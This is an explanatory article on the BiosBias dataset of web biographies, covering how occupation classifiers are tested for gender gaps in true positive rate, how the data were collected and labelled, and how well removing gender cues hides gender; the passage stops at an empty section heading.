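# The BiosBias dataset: testing occupation classifiers for gender gaps in accuracy

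## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

BiosBias is a collection of 397,340 short English biographies from public web pages. Researchers use it to test whether a program that guesses people's occupations from text is equally accurate for women and men. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Bias in Bios*, and many later papers call the dataset by that title. Each biography describes someone in one of 28 occupations, such as nurse, surgeon, professor or rapper. The program reads the biography with the occupation removed and guesses the occupation. The researcher then compares how often the program was right for women and for men.

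Researchers still use the test. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) applies it to language models (the programs behind chatbots) trained on machine-written text, and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests 16 language models on the same 28-occupation task.

### One biography

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain the task with the biography of an invented person, which begins, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." It also lists her 1998 honours degree from Lehigh University and her long experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

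The opening sentence states the person's occupation, so the researchers remove it and use the occupation as the correct answer. The classifier must predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which also makes some other occupations on the list plausible, such as surgeon, physician and dietitian. The text also contains "She" and "Nancy", which are explicit gender cues, meaning names, pronouns or titles that state or strongly signal the subject's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues run the task once with such words in place and once after deleting them, a step they call scrubbing.

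A program that does this job is a classifier, which takes a description of a case and returns one answer from a fixed list. The correct answer is the case's label, here "nurse". A learning algorithm works out the classifier's rules from training data, which are examples with their labels attached, in this case about 258,000 biographies. In the simplest model in the 2019 paper, the algorithm finds a weight for each word and each occupation, so "patient" might count towards nurse and against architect. If most of the nurses in the training data are women, "she" can also get a weight that counts towards nurse, because it helps predict the occupation.

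The researchers hold back a quarter of the biographies, 99,335 of them, as test data. The classifier is not trained on these, so its score on them reflects how well it handles unfamiliar people rather than how well it has memorised its training data. The researchers use another tenth of the biographies to adjust the classifier's settings. All the comparisons between women and men use the test data.

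### Right about everyone, right about nurses

The most obvious score, overall accuracy, is the fraction of biographies given the right occupation, and it can be very misleading. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a program that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. The program is nearly always right, but it is useless. Similarly, 118,400 of the biographies in BiosBias are of professors, so a program that always answered "professor" would score about 30 per cent while getting every other occupation wrong.

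De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore use the true positive rate, or TPR. For women nurses, it is the fraction of biographies of women with the label "nurse" that the classifier also calls "nurse". In symbols, for gender *g* and occupation *y*:

TPR(*g*, *y*) = P(predicted occupation = *y* | gender = *g*, true occupation = *y*)

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". The TPR gap is the women's rate minus the men's rate in the same occupation, so it is negative when the classifier correctly identifies that occupation for a smaller share of women than of men.

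An invented example shows how the TPR gap differs from a gap in overall accuracy. Suppose 100 women include 90 nurses and 10 surgeons, and 100 men include 10 nurses and 90 surgeons. If a classifier recognises 90 per cent of nurses and 60 per cent of surgeons, whatever their gender, it will be right about 87 of the women and 63 of the men. The TPR gap is zero in both occupations, but overall accuracy is 24 points higher for the women because more of them hold the job that is easier to recognise.

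Equal overall accuracy can also hide gender gaps within occupations. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. The classifier recognises 90 per cent of women nurses and 60 per cent of men nurses, with the figures reversed for surgeons. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent for both genders, but it misses 40 per cent of women surgeons and 10 per cent of men surgeons.

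### Why guess occupations at all

The choice of task came from recruiting. Two of the nine people who wrote *Bias in Bios* worked at LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The paper starts from the observation that people now keep a professional presence online, which automated systems read to advertise vacancies and find candidates. Such a system has to judge what someone does, what they are good at and what they might do next. Current occupation ought to be the easiest of these to determine. Some networking sites have a field for it, but a personal website often has only prose, so recruiters end up reading through candidates' pages to work it out, a task that a classifier would do for them.

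Suppose a recruiter searches such a system for nurses, and the classifier has labeled Nancy Lee, a nurse, as a dietitian. Nobody has rejected her, but she won't appear in the results and will probably never know that anyone was looking. *Classification* describes such a miss as a denied opportunity in settings such as hiring, where a positive decision is desirable. The TPR measures how often the classifier avoids these misses, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

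This is more careful than much of the field was at the time. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power*. They argued that the word carries a moral judgement, so papers that use it should explain who is harmed, how, and why that is wrong. They distinguished allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four, including *Bias in Bios*, proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

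### Equality of opportunity

De-Arteaga and colleagues relate their TPR gap to a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out for machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Researchers in educational testing already knew similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, as *Classification* notes. The main example in the 2016 paper is lending. Among people who would repay a loan, the same fraction should get one in every group. If *Y* = 1 stands for someone who would repay, *Ŷ* = 1 for someone the lender approves, and *A* for the person's group, the criterion is:

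P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

Both sides are true positive rates. BiosBias has 28 possible answers where the lender has two, so De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the rates separately for each occupation. For surgeons, they test whether the classifier correctly identifies the same share of women as of men. The criterion assumes that a positive answer benefits the person who receives it. Being classified under the right occupation plausibly does benefit someone a recruiter might be searching for.

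Demographic parity, a rival criterion, requires equal approval rates across groups, whether or not people would repay. Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect predictor fails it when the groups differ in how often they repay. The same problem arises with occupations. If most surgeons are men, a flawless classifier will label more men than women as surgeons and so fail demographic parity, but it will satisfy equal opportunity because its TPR is 100 per cent for both groups. Work on BiosBias uses both kinds of measure. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* compares true positive rates, while *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* compares the spread of occupations predicted for women with the spread predicted for men. A "gap" reported on the same biographies can therefore refer to different measures in different papers.

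Equal opportunity is also fairly lenient, because it doesn't restrict which wrong occupations a classifier predicts. A classifier could miss women and men surgeons equally often, call all the missed women nurses and all the missed men physicians, and still have a TPR gap of zero. It would fail equalized odds, a stricter criterion from Hardt and colleagues, which requires that the prediction not depend on group among people with the same true label.

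### A stand-in for hiring

BiosBias tests one small step that a recruiting system might take, using text that its subjects may have written for some other purpose. It contains no vacancies, applications or hiring decisions. Nancy Lee's label gives her occupation, but not whether a hospital should employ her or whether one did.

Later work has sometimes blurred the distinction between classifying occupations and recruiting. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a doctoral thesis, says that the task mirrors real applications such as job recommendation. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) came closer to recruiting by treating 50,000 of the biographies as candidates for 76,000 advertised jobs. However, it counted a match as correct whenever the occupations agreed, so any surgeon was a correct match for any surgeon's job.

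The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) lists BiosBias among hiring datasets but notes that it was originally built for occupation classification. The survey also lists IT Resumes, which contains about 900,000 résumés from the actual hiring records of eight US firms. Researchers can use them to study whether the way women and men describe themselves affects who gets hired. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied Jobindex, a working recruitment service. It measured the gender balance of the candidates put forward for each job and how many of those contacted responded positively, but even at Jobindex, recruiters seldom learned who got the job.

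The choice of label also matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses a company that trains a hiring model on a substitute for the outcome it cares about. The model can then pass a fairness check because the check relies on the same biased substitute. Occupation labels could cause a similar problem. If medical schools had kept women out of surgery, the women they excluded would not appear in BiosBias as surgeons. A classifier could recognise the few women who became surgeons as reliably as it recognises the men, and its TPR gap for surgeons would be zero.

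A good score on BiosBias is therefore weak evidence about any real recruiting system. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) presents a benchmark closer to recruiting than BiosBias, but still warns that good results do not show that a model is fair and that the benchmark is not an audit of a hiring system.

### A gap, its cause, and whether it is unjust

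Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80 of every 100 male surgeons and 70 of every 100 female surgeons. The gap in true positive rate (TPR), the women's rate minus the men's, is minus 10 percentage points. This gap is a measurement, and little about it is open to dispute apart from sampling error.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify. The classifier may have learned to treat "she" as evidence that someone is not a surgeon. Or the biographies may differ, because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, women and men may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things within an occupation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that real-world text can already contain society's biases, which makes it difficult to tell whether a bias comes from the model or the data.

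Hardt and colleagues proved that more careful counting cannot remove this difficulty. Their proof compares two imaginary worlds, which can be pictured as two lenders. In the first, 88 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B repay their loans. The lender also has a financial record for each person, which is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score takes that record and adds a bonus for belonging to A and a penalty for belonging to B, which looks like profiling. In the second world, repayment depends only on wealth, group A happens to be richer, and the most accurate score is just wealth. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the statistics for score, group and repayment are exactly the same in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three things must therefore give the same result for both lenders.

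The TPR gap is a test of this kind, since it uses only the predicted occupation, the gender and the true occupation. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate. They do not regard either a violation or a pass as proof of whether a classifier is fair.

Whether a gap is unjust is a moral question, and De-Arteaga and colleagues rely on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman to address it. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman defends a general duty not to compound earlier wrongs, starting from a 1969 US appeals court ruling against a seniority system that effectively kept African-American workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. On this view, if women are scarce among surgeons because of past discrimination, a classifier that also overlooks the women who did become surgeons compounds that injustice.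 Biographies alone cannot establish whether past discrimination caused the scarcity. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2021), Hellman describes compounding as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen disputes that a group disadvantage of this sort is unjust in itself. He objects that a disadvantage in one benefit may be harmless if the overall distribution is just, and that justice concerns individuals while indirect discrimination concerns group averages. He also argues that the opposing view needs a strict egalitarianism, which can be accused of favouring levelling down, or making some people worse off while helping nobody. The levelling-down objection applies rather directly to BiosBias, because a developer can close a TPR gap by making the classifier worse at recognising men.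 The point about averages seems weaker here because, although a TPR is an average, each miss counted in it is a particular surgeon whom a recruiter might not find.

How to interpret a gap between a classifier's accuracy for women and its accuracy for men depends first on whose biographies it classified.

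## Collecting and labelling the biographies

A program selected the people in BiosBias by finding sentences about them that fitted a template. It took each person's occupation from the same sentence, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues label nearly 400,000 biographies without reading them. However, each rule in the program can leave people out or mislabel them.

### Searching the web archive

The biographies come from Common Crawl, an open repository of web pages collected by automated programs. De-Arteaga and colleagues used text-only versions of sixteen of its archives, from 2014 to 2018. Microsoft, which hosts their code, estimates that a machine with 64 processor cores needs about six hours to process each archive, or four days for all sixteen.

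The program kept lines that start with two capitalised words, presumably a name, followed by "is a" or "is an", an optional modifier and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The job titles came from the Standard Occupational Classification, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to sort jobs.

This rigid template misses many biographies, such as those that open with "I am a nurse" or "Nancy Lee has worked in hospitals since 1998." These omissions matter more if women and men open their biographies differently, which they may. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women were more modest than men about their accomplishments and less likely to fill in free-form fields. A woman who plays down her title is presumably less likely to begin with it, and therefore less likely to be included in the dataset.

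The template and the pronouns are also English. *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021) tried to extend the test to three Indian languages but found no suitable biographies in those languages on Common Crawl. It used English biographies run through Google Translate instead, so the translated texts still describe people from the English-language web. He, Xia and colleagues (2022) point out in *MABEL* that nouns in some languages, such as Spanish and German, can have masculine and feminine forms, which is a further obstacle. A job title alone can then reveal someone's gender.

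### One occupation each

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the occupations by counting job titles in a small part of Common Crawl and keeping the 28 most frequent. The list therefore consists of jobs whose holders tend to have a short biography online. It includes poets, DJs, rappers and filmmakers, but not electricians, cleaners or lorry drivers.

The researchers also merged some titles. Anyone whose title was "professor" with a modifier, such as "economics professor", became simply a professor, which is partly why the dataset has so many professors. The merged group contains people whose work and vocabulary have little in common. For example, one copy of BiosBias on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, gives the label "professor" to both a man who trained in urology and studies treatments at New York University and a woman who is a registered landscape architect.

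Both labels are probably true, but a classifier that predicted "surgeon" for the first person or "architect" for the second would be marked wrong for a sensible answer. The label records only the job that the opening sentence stated in the right form. If women surgeons who also teach introduce themselves as professors more often or less often than men do, the make-up of both groups changes before any classifier processes the text.

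Cutting the first sentence doesn't always remove the occupation, because later sentences sometimes state it too. In the Hugging Face preview, one lawyer's biography includes the words "as an attorney he continues to help others", and a psychologist's includes "is a psychologist who has worked". Such biographies probably raise the TPR for both genders and shrink the gap between them, because a classifier can use the occupation word and rely less on "she" or "he".

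The last step removes duplicates, because the same biography can appear on several sites and in several archives. The program treats two entries as the same person if the first name, last name and occupation match, and either there is no middle name or one middle name is the beginning of the other. For example, two nurses listed as "Nancy J Lee" and "Nancy Jane Lee" would count as one person.

This rule can remove distinct people and keep duplicates. It treats two different nurses called Nancy Lee as one person, so people with common names are more likely to be dropped. It counts the same nurse twice if one page calls her Nan, or if she changed her surname when she married, which women do far more often than men. Someone with one page as a poet and another as a professor also appears twice. If one entry lands in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier is tested on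 someone whose details it may already have learned.

### Gender from pronouns

The program labels each subject female or male from the pronouns in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the label probably matches how people identify themselves, because web biographies are typically written by their subjects or by someone who knows them. They acknowledge that a binary label is a simplification that "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". The test therefore cannot measure how a classifier treats non-binary people.

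The argument about self-identification looks weak for part of the dataset. Many entries in the preview evidently come from online directories of doctors and nurses. They list the insurers that a doctor accepts, patients' star ratings or, in one case, payments from medical companies. Some are formulaic, and the entries for a nurse and a psychologist share a clumsy phrase about "years of diverse experiences". Two consist of little more than a registry number, an address and a phone number. The subjects almost certainly didn't write these entries, and the choice of "he" or "she" probably came from a database.

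Who wrote the biographies also affects how to interpret a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between women's and men's texts, one of which is that the two groups present themselves differently. But they acknowledge that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote their own biographies. A directory template presents everyone in much the same way, so for physicians, dentists and nurses, a difference in wording may depend as much on which directory listed them as on anything they chose to write.

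The gender label can also be wrong. One teacher in the preview has a man's first name and the label "female". The remaining text has no pronoun, but it mentions a "Ms High School", where "Ms" presumably stands for middle school. The program seems to have treated "Ms" as the title. Other entries with no pronoun, only "Mr." or "Ms.", also have a gender label, which supports this explanation.

The gender label describes the subject of the biography, but *TaCo* (2023), a later paper on removing information such as gender from a classifier's internal workings, treats it as the gender of the biography's author.

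### Who ended up in the dataset

Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406. The biographies range from 18 to 194 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), with a median of 72. De-Arteaga and colleagues split each occupation's biographies into 65% for training, 10% for validation (adjusting settings) and 25% for testing, so each occupation makes up the same fraction of all three sets. They wanted the validation and test sets to be large because some occupations have so few women or so few men.

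*Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) gives counts by gender for all 28 occupations. The counts come from a later copy of the dataset with 393,423 biographies, so they differ slightly from the 2019 figures. The two are close where they can be compared, with women making up 14.9 per cent of surgeons in the later copy and 14.6 per cent in the original test data.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
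|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Poet | 3,441 | 3,570 | 49% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 10% |
| All 28 occupations | 182,102 | 211,321 | 46% |

In eleven of the 28 occupations, at least 80 per cent of the biographies are about one gender. Women make up between 45 and 55 per cent in only six. Occupation is therefore a modest clue to gender across the whole dataset. *TaCo* reports that guessing gender from occupation alone is 62 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent for always guessing "man". Some groups are also small. If a quarter of the biographies were used for testing, only about 34 of the 136 women rappers would be included, so a handful of mistakes could greatly change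 the measured gap.

Professors outnumber nurses by six to one in the dataset, which is not true of the workforce. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from workers in general, but think this unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems reasonable for a claim about how classifiers behave when trained on text like this, but applying the numbers to a real pool of candidates would be riskier. The 15 per cent for surgeons is the share of women among surgeons with a suitable English biography on the web, and surgeons without one are missing from both the training and test data.

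### Errors that nobody has counted

There appears to be no published audit of the occupation labels, gender labels or duplicates in BiosBias. Two smaller datasets derived from it provide some information about the occupation labels. For *medical-bios*, researchers took 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations and collected human explanations of the occupation label for 100 of them, but these explanations assume that the label is correct. The dataset *bias in bios verified software devs only* contains biographies of software engineers whose label an AI system has apparently confirmed. It leaves out the biographies that failed the check, so it doesn't show how often the label is wrong.

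The Hugging Face preview shows the kinds of problems an audit would find, but a few dozen entries are not enough to estimate how common they are. One entry labelled "psychologist" is a summary of a theory of human needs and contains nothing about the theorist's life. An entry for a composer is a music review. The text for one poet continues into notes about three other writers, so the classifier also receives text about the wrong people.

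Wrong occupation labels mostly lower the TPR for both genders, and they distort the gap only if they are more common for one gender. Wrong gender labels distort the gap most where one gender is rare. Suppose the program got the gender of one nurse in every hundred wrong, at random. With the counts in the table, about 170 women would be labelled as men and 17 men as women. Roughly one in eleven of those labelled as men would then be a woman. If the classifier recognises women nurses more reliably, these mislabelled women would raise the men's measured TPR, and the measured gap would be smaller than the real one.

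The formulaic directory entries cause a different problem. The duplicate rule does not remove them because their names differ, even though their texts are nearly identical. The same template can therefore appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier's accuracy on these entries is a poor guide to how well it would classify individually written biographies.

### Copies of different sizes

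Microsoft published code that rebuilds the dataset, and later copies do not all match the original.

| Version | Total | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 2019 | 397,340 | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 |
| Copy in a 2020 paper | 393,423 | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 |
| Copy in a 2022 paper | 206,511 | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face copy | 396,189 | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 |

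The 2020 copy comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). *Null It Out* reports that 5,557 biographies were no longer on the web and gives the size of the original as 399,000, more than the 397,340 De-Arteaga and colleagues reported. Eshuijs and colleagues have the same total as Ravfogel and colleagues, and they have 1,407 rappers, one more than the original had, so this copy is not simply the original with some entries missing.

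He and colleagues recovered only 206,511 biographies, about half the original number, and do not explain the shortfall. Their run may have been incomplete, since the code works through the archives in many parallel processes with time limits. They also report a 65/25/10 split for training, validation and test. This swaps the original validation and test shares and would leave about 20,700 biographies for the test, a fifth of the number in the original test set, but it may just be an error in the write-up. He and colleagues mark the measures that Ravfogel and colleagues used on BiosBias as directly comparable with their own, although Ravfogel and colleagues had almost twice as many biographies.

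The Hugging Face copy is the easiest to obtain, but its size doesn't match its stated origin. LabHC, the account that shares it, says it is the version from Ravfogel and colleagues, which is slightly smaller than the original because 5,557 biographies were unavailable. However, the copy's three parts total 396,189 biographies, which is 2,766 more than Ravfogel and colleagues had and only 1,151 fewer than the original. Most of the extra biographies seem to be of physicians. LabHC's percentages imply about 41,000 physicians, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues counted 38,565. The copy probably comes from a different run of the code, so its test data may not match those in *Null It Out*.

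Researchers also alter their copies of the dataset. Eshuijs and colleagues ran part of their study on only the eight occupations with at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test data. By their counts, this leaves out nurses and surgeons, two of the most gendered occupations. The accuracy of their standard classifier rose from 81.0 per cent on all 28 occupations to 86.8 per cent on the eight. For *TaCo*, researchers deleted email addresses, web addresses and doubled punctuation, and made a separate version without explicit gender cues, called Bios-neutral.

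It matters more whether a copy of the dataset still contains those cues than whether it is missing a few thousand entries. Microsoft's code outputs two texts for each person: the full biography, in the field "raw", and a scrubbed version, in the field "bio". It also outputs a number that marks where the first sentence of the full biography ends. A researcher can therefore run the test with and without the cues from the same file.

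The Hugging Face copy has only one text field, "hard_text", which omits the first sentence of each biography but keeps names and pronouns. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, used a training set of exactly the same size and note that it still contains these cues. The cues were useful to them because they wanted to locate gender information inside image generators. An occupation classification study that uses the Hugging Face copy unchanged runs only the version of the test in which the classifier can learn from "she" and "he". To run the scrubbed version, researchers need to delete the names and pronouns first.

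## Removing gender cues and checking what remains

Deleting names and pronouns from a biography takes little code, but checking whether the text still reveals the subject's gender is harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to orchestra auditions. Many orchestras have candidates play behind a curtain, and they often also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take off their shoes, because the jury can hear footsteps. Deleting only names and pronouns is like using only the curtain, because it can leave other cues to gender in the text.

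### The 2019 rule

*Bias in Bios* removes gender cues by deleting the subject's first name and every occurrence of eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. This works well on Nancy Lee's biography, where it removes "She" and "Nancy" and leaves a degree, a date and some areas of clinical experience.

It works less well on more personal biographies, such as this invented one:

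> She graduated from Wellesley College, where she led her sorority. Mrs Lee was an actress before she retrained. Nancy lives in Boston with her husband, David, and is a mother of two.

After scrubbing, it becomes:

> graduated from Wellesley College, where led sorority. Lee was an actress before retrained. lives in Boston with husband, David, and is a mother of two.

The rule has removed seven words, but the text is still obviously about a woman. It still mentions Wellesley, a women's college, and "sorority", "actress", "husband", "mother" and "Miss" are not among the eleven words the rule removes. A nickname such as "Nan" would presumably stay in too. The rule also deletes words regardless of whom they refer to. In a biography of a surgeon who took over a colleague's practice when "he" retired, it deletes "he", even though the word gives no clue to the surgeon's gender.

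### Longer word lists

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) describe a longer list for BiosBias that also removes "husband" and "wife". However, "husband" ranks first in their table of words that still reveal gender after scrubbing, so they probably used a shorter list than the one they describe.

*TaCo* replaces words instead of deleting them. It changes any first name found on a published list to "Sam" and uses a dictionary to swap other gendered words. This would catch David as well as Nancy, but a first name missing from the list stays in the text, even if it is the subject's own.

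Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed a list of 29 words, including "sorority", "mother" and "waitress", from résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They also removed names, email addresses, web links and hobbies. They then trained a classifier to guess gender from the remaining text. The most predictive words included "his" and "actress", which were not on the list, and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta", which presumably came from the names of sororities.

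In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) edited letters recommending applicants to a US medical training programme. They merged two published word lists, added plurals and contractions, and changed every male word to its female counterpart, so "father" became "mother" and all the applicants appeared to be women. Unlike deletion, this keeps the sentences grammatical.

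None of these lists includes Wellesley, a women's college. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment that removed the applicant's college along with names, pronouns and titles. A classifier could still predict gender and race quite accurately from the remaining text.

### Guessing gender from scrubbed text

Nobody can list every word that hints at gender, so researchers check for remaining hints by training a second classifier on the scrubbed biographies to predict "female" or "male" instead of an occupation. If it predicts the gender of people outside its training data better than chance, the biographies still contain gender information.

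The level of chance is easy to get wrong because occupation is itself a clue to gender. Someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess the more common gender in each of the 28 occupations, such as "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons. *TaCo*'s 62 per cent comes from this strategy. The figure isn't much higher because guessing "man" for professors, the most common occupation, is right only 55 per cent of the time.

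A gender classifier can use the same strategy without seeing the occupation labels, because words such as "patients" and "software" reveal the occupation. It could therefore score 62 per cent on the whole dataset even if women and men in the same occupation had indistinguishable biographies. *TaCo* treats 62 per cent as the minimum, because any text that fully reveals the occupation can be used to predict gender at least that accurately.

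The sample needs equal numbers of women and men within each occupation, not just overall. If all the women were nurses and all the men were surgeons, a classifier could guess gender perfectly from medical vocabulary alone.

Bayes' theorem shows why. For a scrubbed biography *x* of someone in occupation *y*:

P(woman | *x*, *y*) / P(man | *x*, *y*) = [P(*x* | woman, *y*) / P(*x* | man, *y*)] × [P(woman | *y*) / P(man | *y*)]

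The left side is the odds that the biography is about a woman. The first ratio on the right is the probability of this text for a woman in the occupation divided by its probability for a man, and the second is the number of women in the occupation divided by the number of men. If scrubbing has removed every difference between women's and men's texts, the first ratio is 1 and the odds equal the second. BiosBias has about ten women nurses for every man, so a classifier that always guessed "woman" for nurses would be right 91 per cent of the time, even if the texts contained no gender cues.

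*Bias in Bios* skips this step. It argues that if the texts are identical in this sense, both genders are equally probable and nobody can do better than a random guess. This holds only if the occupation has as many women as men, a condition the paper doesn't state. The omission doesn't affect its results, because the experiment used equal numbers of women and men.

Researchers can make the two groups equal in size by either discarding biographies from the larger group or repeating biographies from the smaller one (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022, *Choose Your Lenses*). De-Arteaga and colleagues discarded biographies, which wastes data but avoids giving the classifier the same few male nurses' biographies repeatedly.

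### How often the guess is right

De-Arteaga and colleagues first dropped every occupation with fewer than 1,000 women or 1,000 men in the training data, which left 21. They drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each, 42,000 in all. For the test set, they drew as many biographies from each of the 42 groups as the smallest group contained. A group with 1,000 training biographies should have about 385 in the test data, so the test set probably contained at least 16,000.

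A bag-of-words classifier trained to predict gender, which uses only the set of words in a text and ignores their order, was right 65.5 per cent of the time. A neural network trained for the same task, which processes the words in sequence, was right 68.2 per cent of the time. Both beat random guessing by more than 15 points, a lead that luck cannot explain with a test set this large.

These classifiers would still be wrong about roughly one person in three, so scrubbing does hide a good deal. However, the check leaves out seven occupations, including some of the most gendered ones. According to the counts that Eshuijs and colleagues published, dietitians, rappers and software engineers all have too few biographies of one gender to qualify. The check therefore doesn't show what scrubbing leaves in their biographies.

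Orgad and colleagues repeated the check with RoBERTa, a language model. They first trained it to predict occupations. RoBERTa turns each biography into a list of numbers, and they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess gender from those numbers. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the probe was right 90.7 per cent of the time with the original biographies and 68.8 per cent with the scrubbed ones.

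The similarity between 68.8 and 68.2 per cent is partly a coincidence, because the two experiments measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from the text, whereas the probe could use only the information left in RoBERTa after it was trained to predict occupations.

*TaCo* reports a much higher figure. Its researchers trained RoBERTa itself to guess gender and reached 99 per cent accuracy on the original biographies and 90 per cent without explicit gender cues. They did not balance the data by occupation, so these figures should be compared with 62 per cent rather than 50. The large gap that remains may be partly due to training data, since their model had far more than the 42,000 biographies used in 2019, and partly to names missing from their list, which may have revealed some people's gender. A balanced test with the 2019 scrubbing rule would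 show how much each of these matters.

A low score from one classifier doesn't prove that the gender information is gone, because a better classifier may detect it. Parasurama and Sedoc showed this with résumés, pairing men's with women's of similar education, experience and skills, which has much the same effect as balancing by occupation. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a classifier rates a woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than it rates a man's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.75, while BigBird, a language model built for long documents, scored 0.82 on the same text.

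Recent results are consistent with this. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 artificial job applications with short biographies to test nine models that turn text into lists of numbers. Gender classifiers built on these models were right 96.9 to 99.5 per cent of the time with the original biographies and 74.5 to 80.2 per cent with scrubbed ones. A large commercial model from OpenAI gave the highest accuracy on scrubbed biographies. The dataset is balanced by gender and occupational sector, but a sector may include both nurses and surgeons, so occupation could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

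Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, as the recommendation letters show. After neutralising gendered words, Alexander and colleagues report that their classifiers predict gender with up to 68 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the probe's score on BiosBias. But 69 per cent of the letters are about men, so always guessing "man" would be slightly more accurate. The researchers rely more on a score that weights both genders equally, and conclude that their classifiers do beat chance.

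Orgad and colleagues also measured compression, because a probe can reach high accuracy partly by memorising examples. The probe trains on gradually larger portions of the data and predicts the rest, and the score is higher when gender is easier to extract. Scrubbing cut the score from 4.12 to 1.70. An untrained RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61, presumably because "she" and "he" still produce different representations in it.

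*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies the same kind of probe to 396,347 BiosBias biographies. It calls a model biased only if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from an untrained copy. The RoBERTa model that scored 4.12 would not count as biased by this definition, even though a probe could predict gender from it with 90.7 per cent accuracy. The definition helps isolate what training adds, but it is a poor guide to whether gender is available to a classifier.

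### The words that give gender away

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a neural network to predict gender and used its attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to a prediction, to find the most influential words. The same five words ranked highest every time they trained it: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A separate test is needed to determine whether the occupation classifier also relies on these words.

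A longer list of obvious words would catch all five. Orgad and colleagues therefore looked at what lies beneath them. They trained a word-based classifier to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, deleted the ten most telling words for each gender, trained it again, and kept repeating the process. They did this for all occupations together and then for nurses alone. A selection of the words they found:

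| Biographies | Words that suggest a woman | Words that suggest a man |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | husband, women, nurse, children, families, reading, listed | chief, computer, software, sports, md, npi, accepts |
| Nurses only | husband, women, midwife, faculty, joining | emergency, forces, mental, vanderbilt, president |

Many of the words in the top row reveal the occupation more than the gender. "Software" suggests a man mainly because most software engineers in BiosBias are men. That explanation doesn't apply among nurses, who all share an occupation, and the remaining words seem to reflect differences in their careers. "Midwife", "emergency" and "mental" suggest specialisms, "forces" presumably refers to military service, and "president" is a senior position. This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that women and men specialise differently within an occupation.

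Some of the other words have little to do with how people present themselves. An "npi" is a registry number for US healthcare providers, and "listed" and "accepts" are typical of the medical directory entries. If one directory has a higher proportion of men than another, its stock phrases become clues to gender. "Vanderbilt", probably the university, may likewise come from a single source with many male nurses.

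### Deleting every telling word

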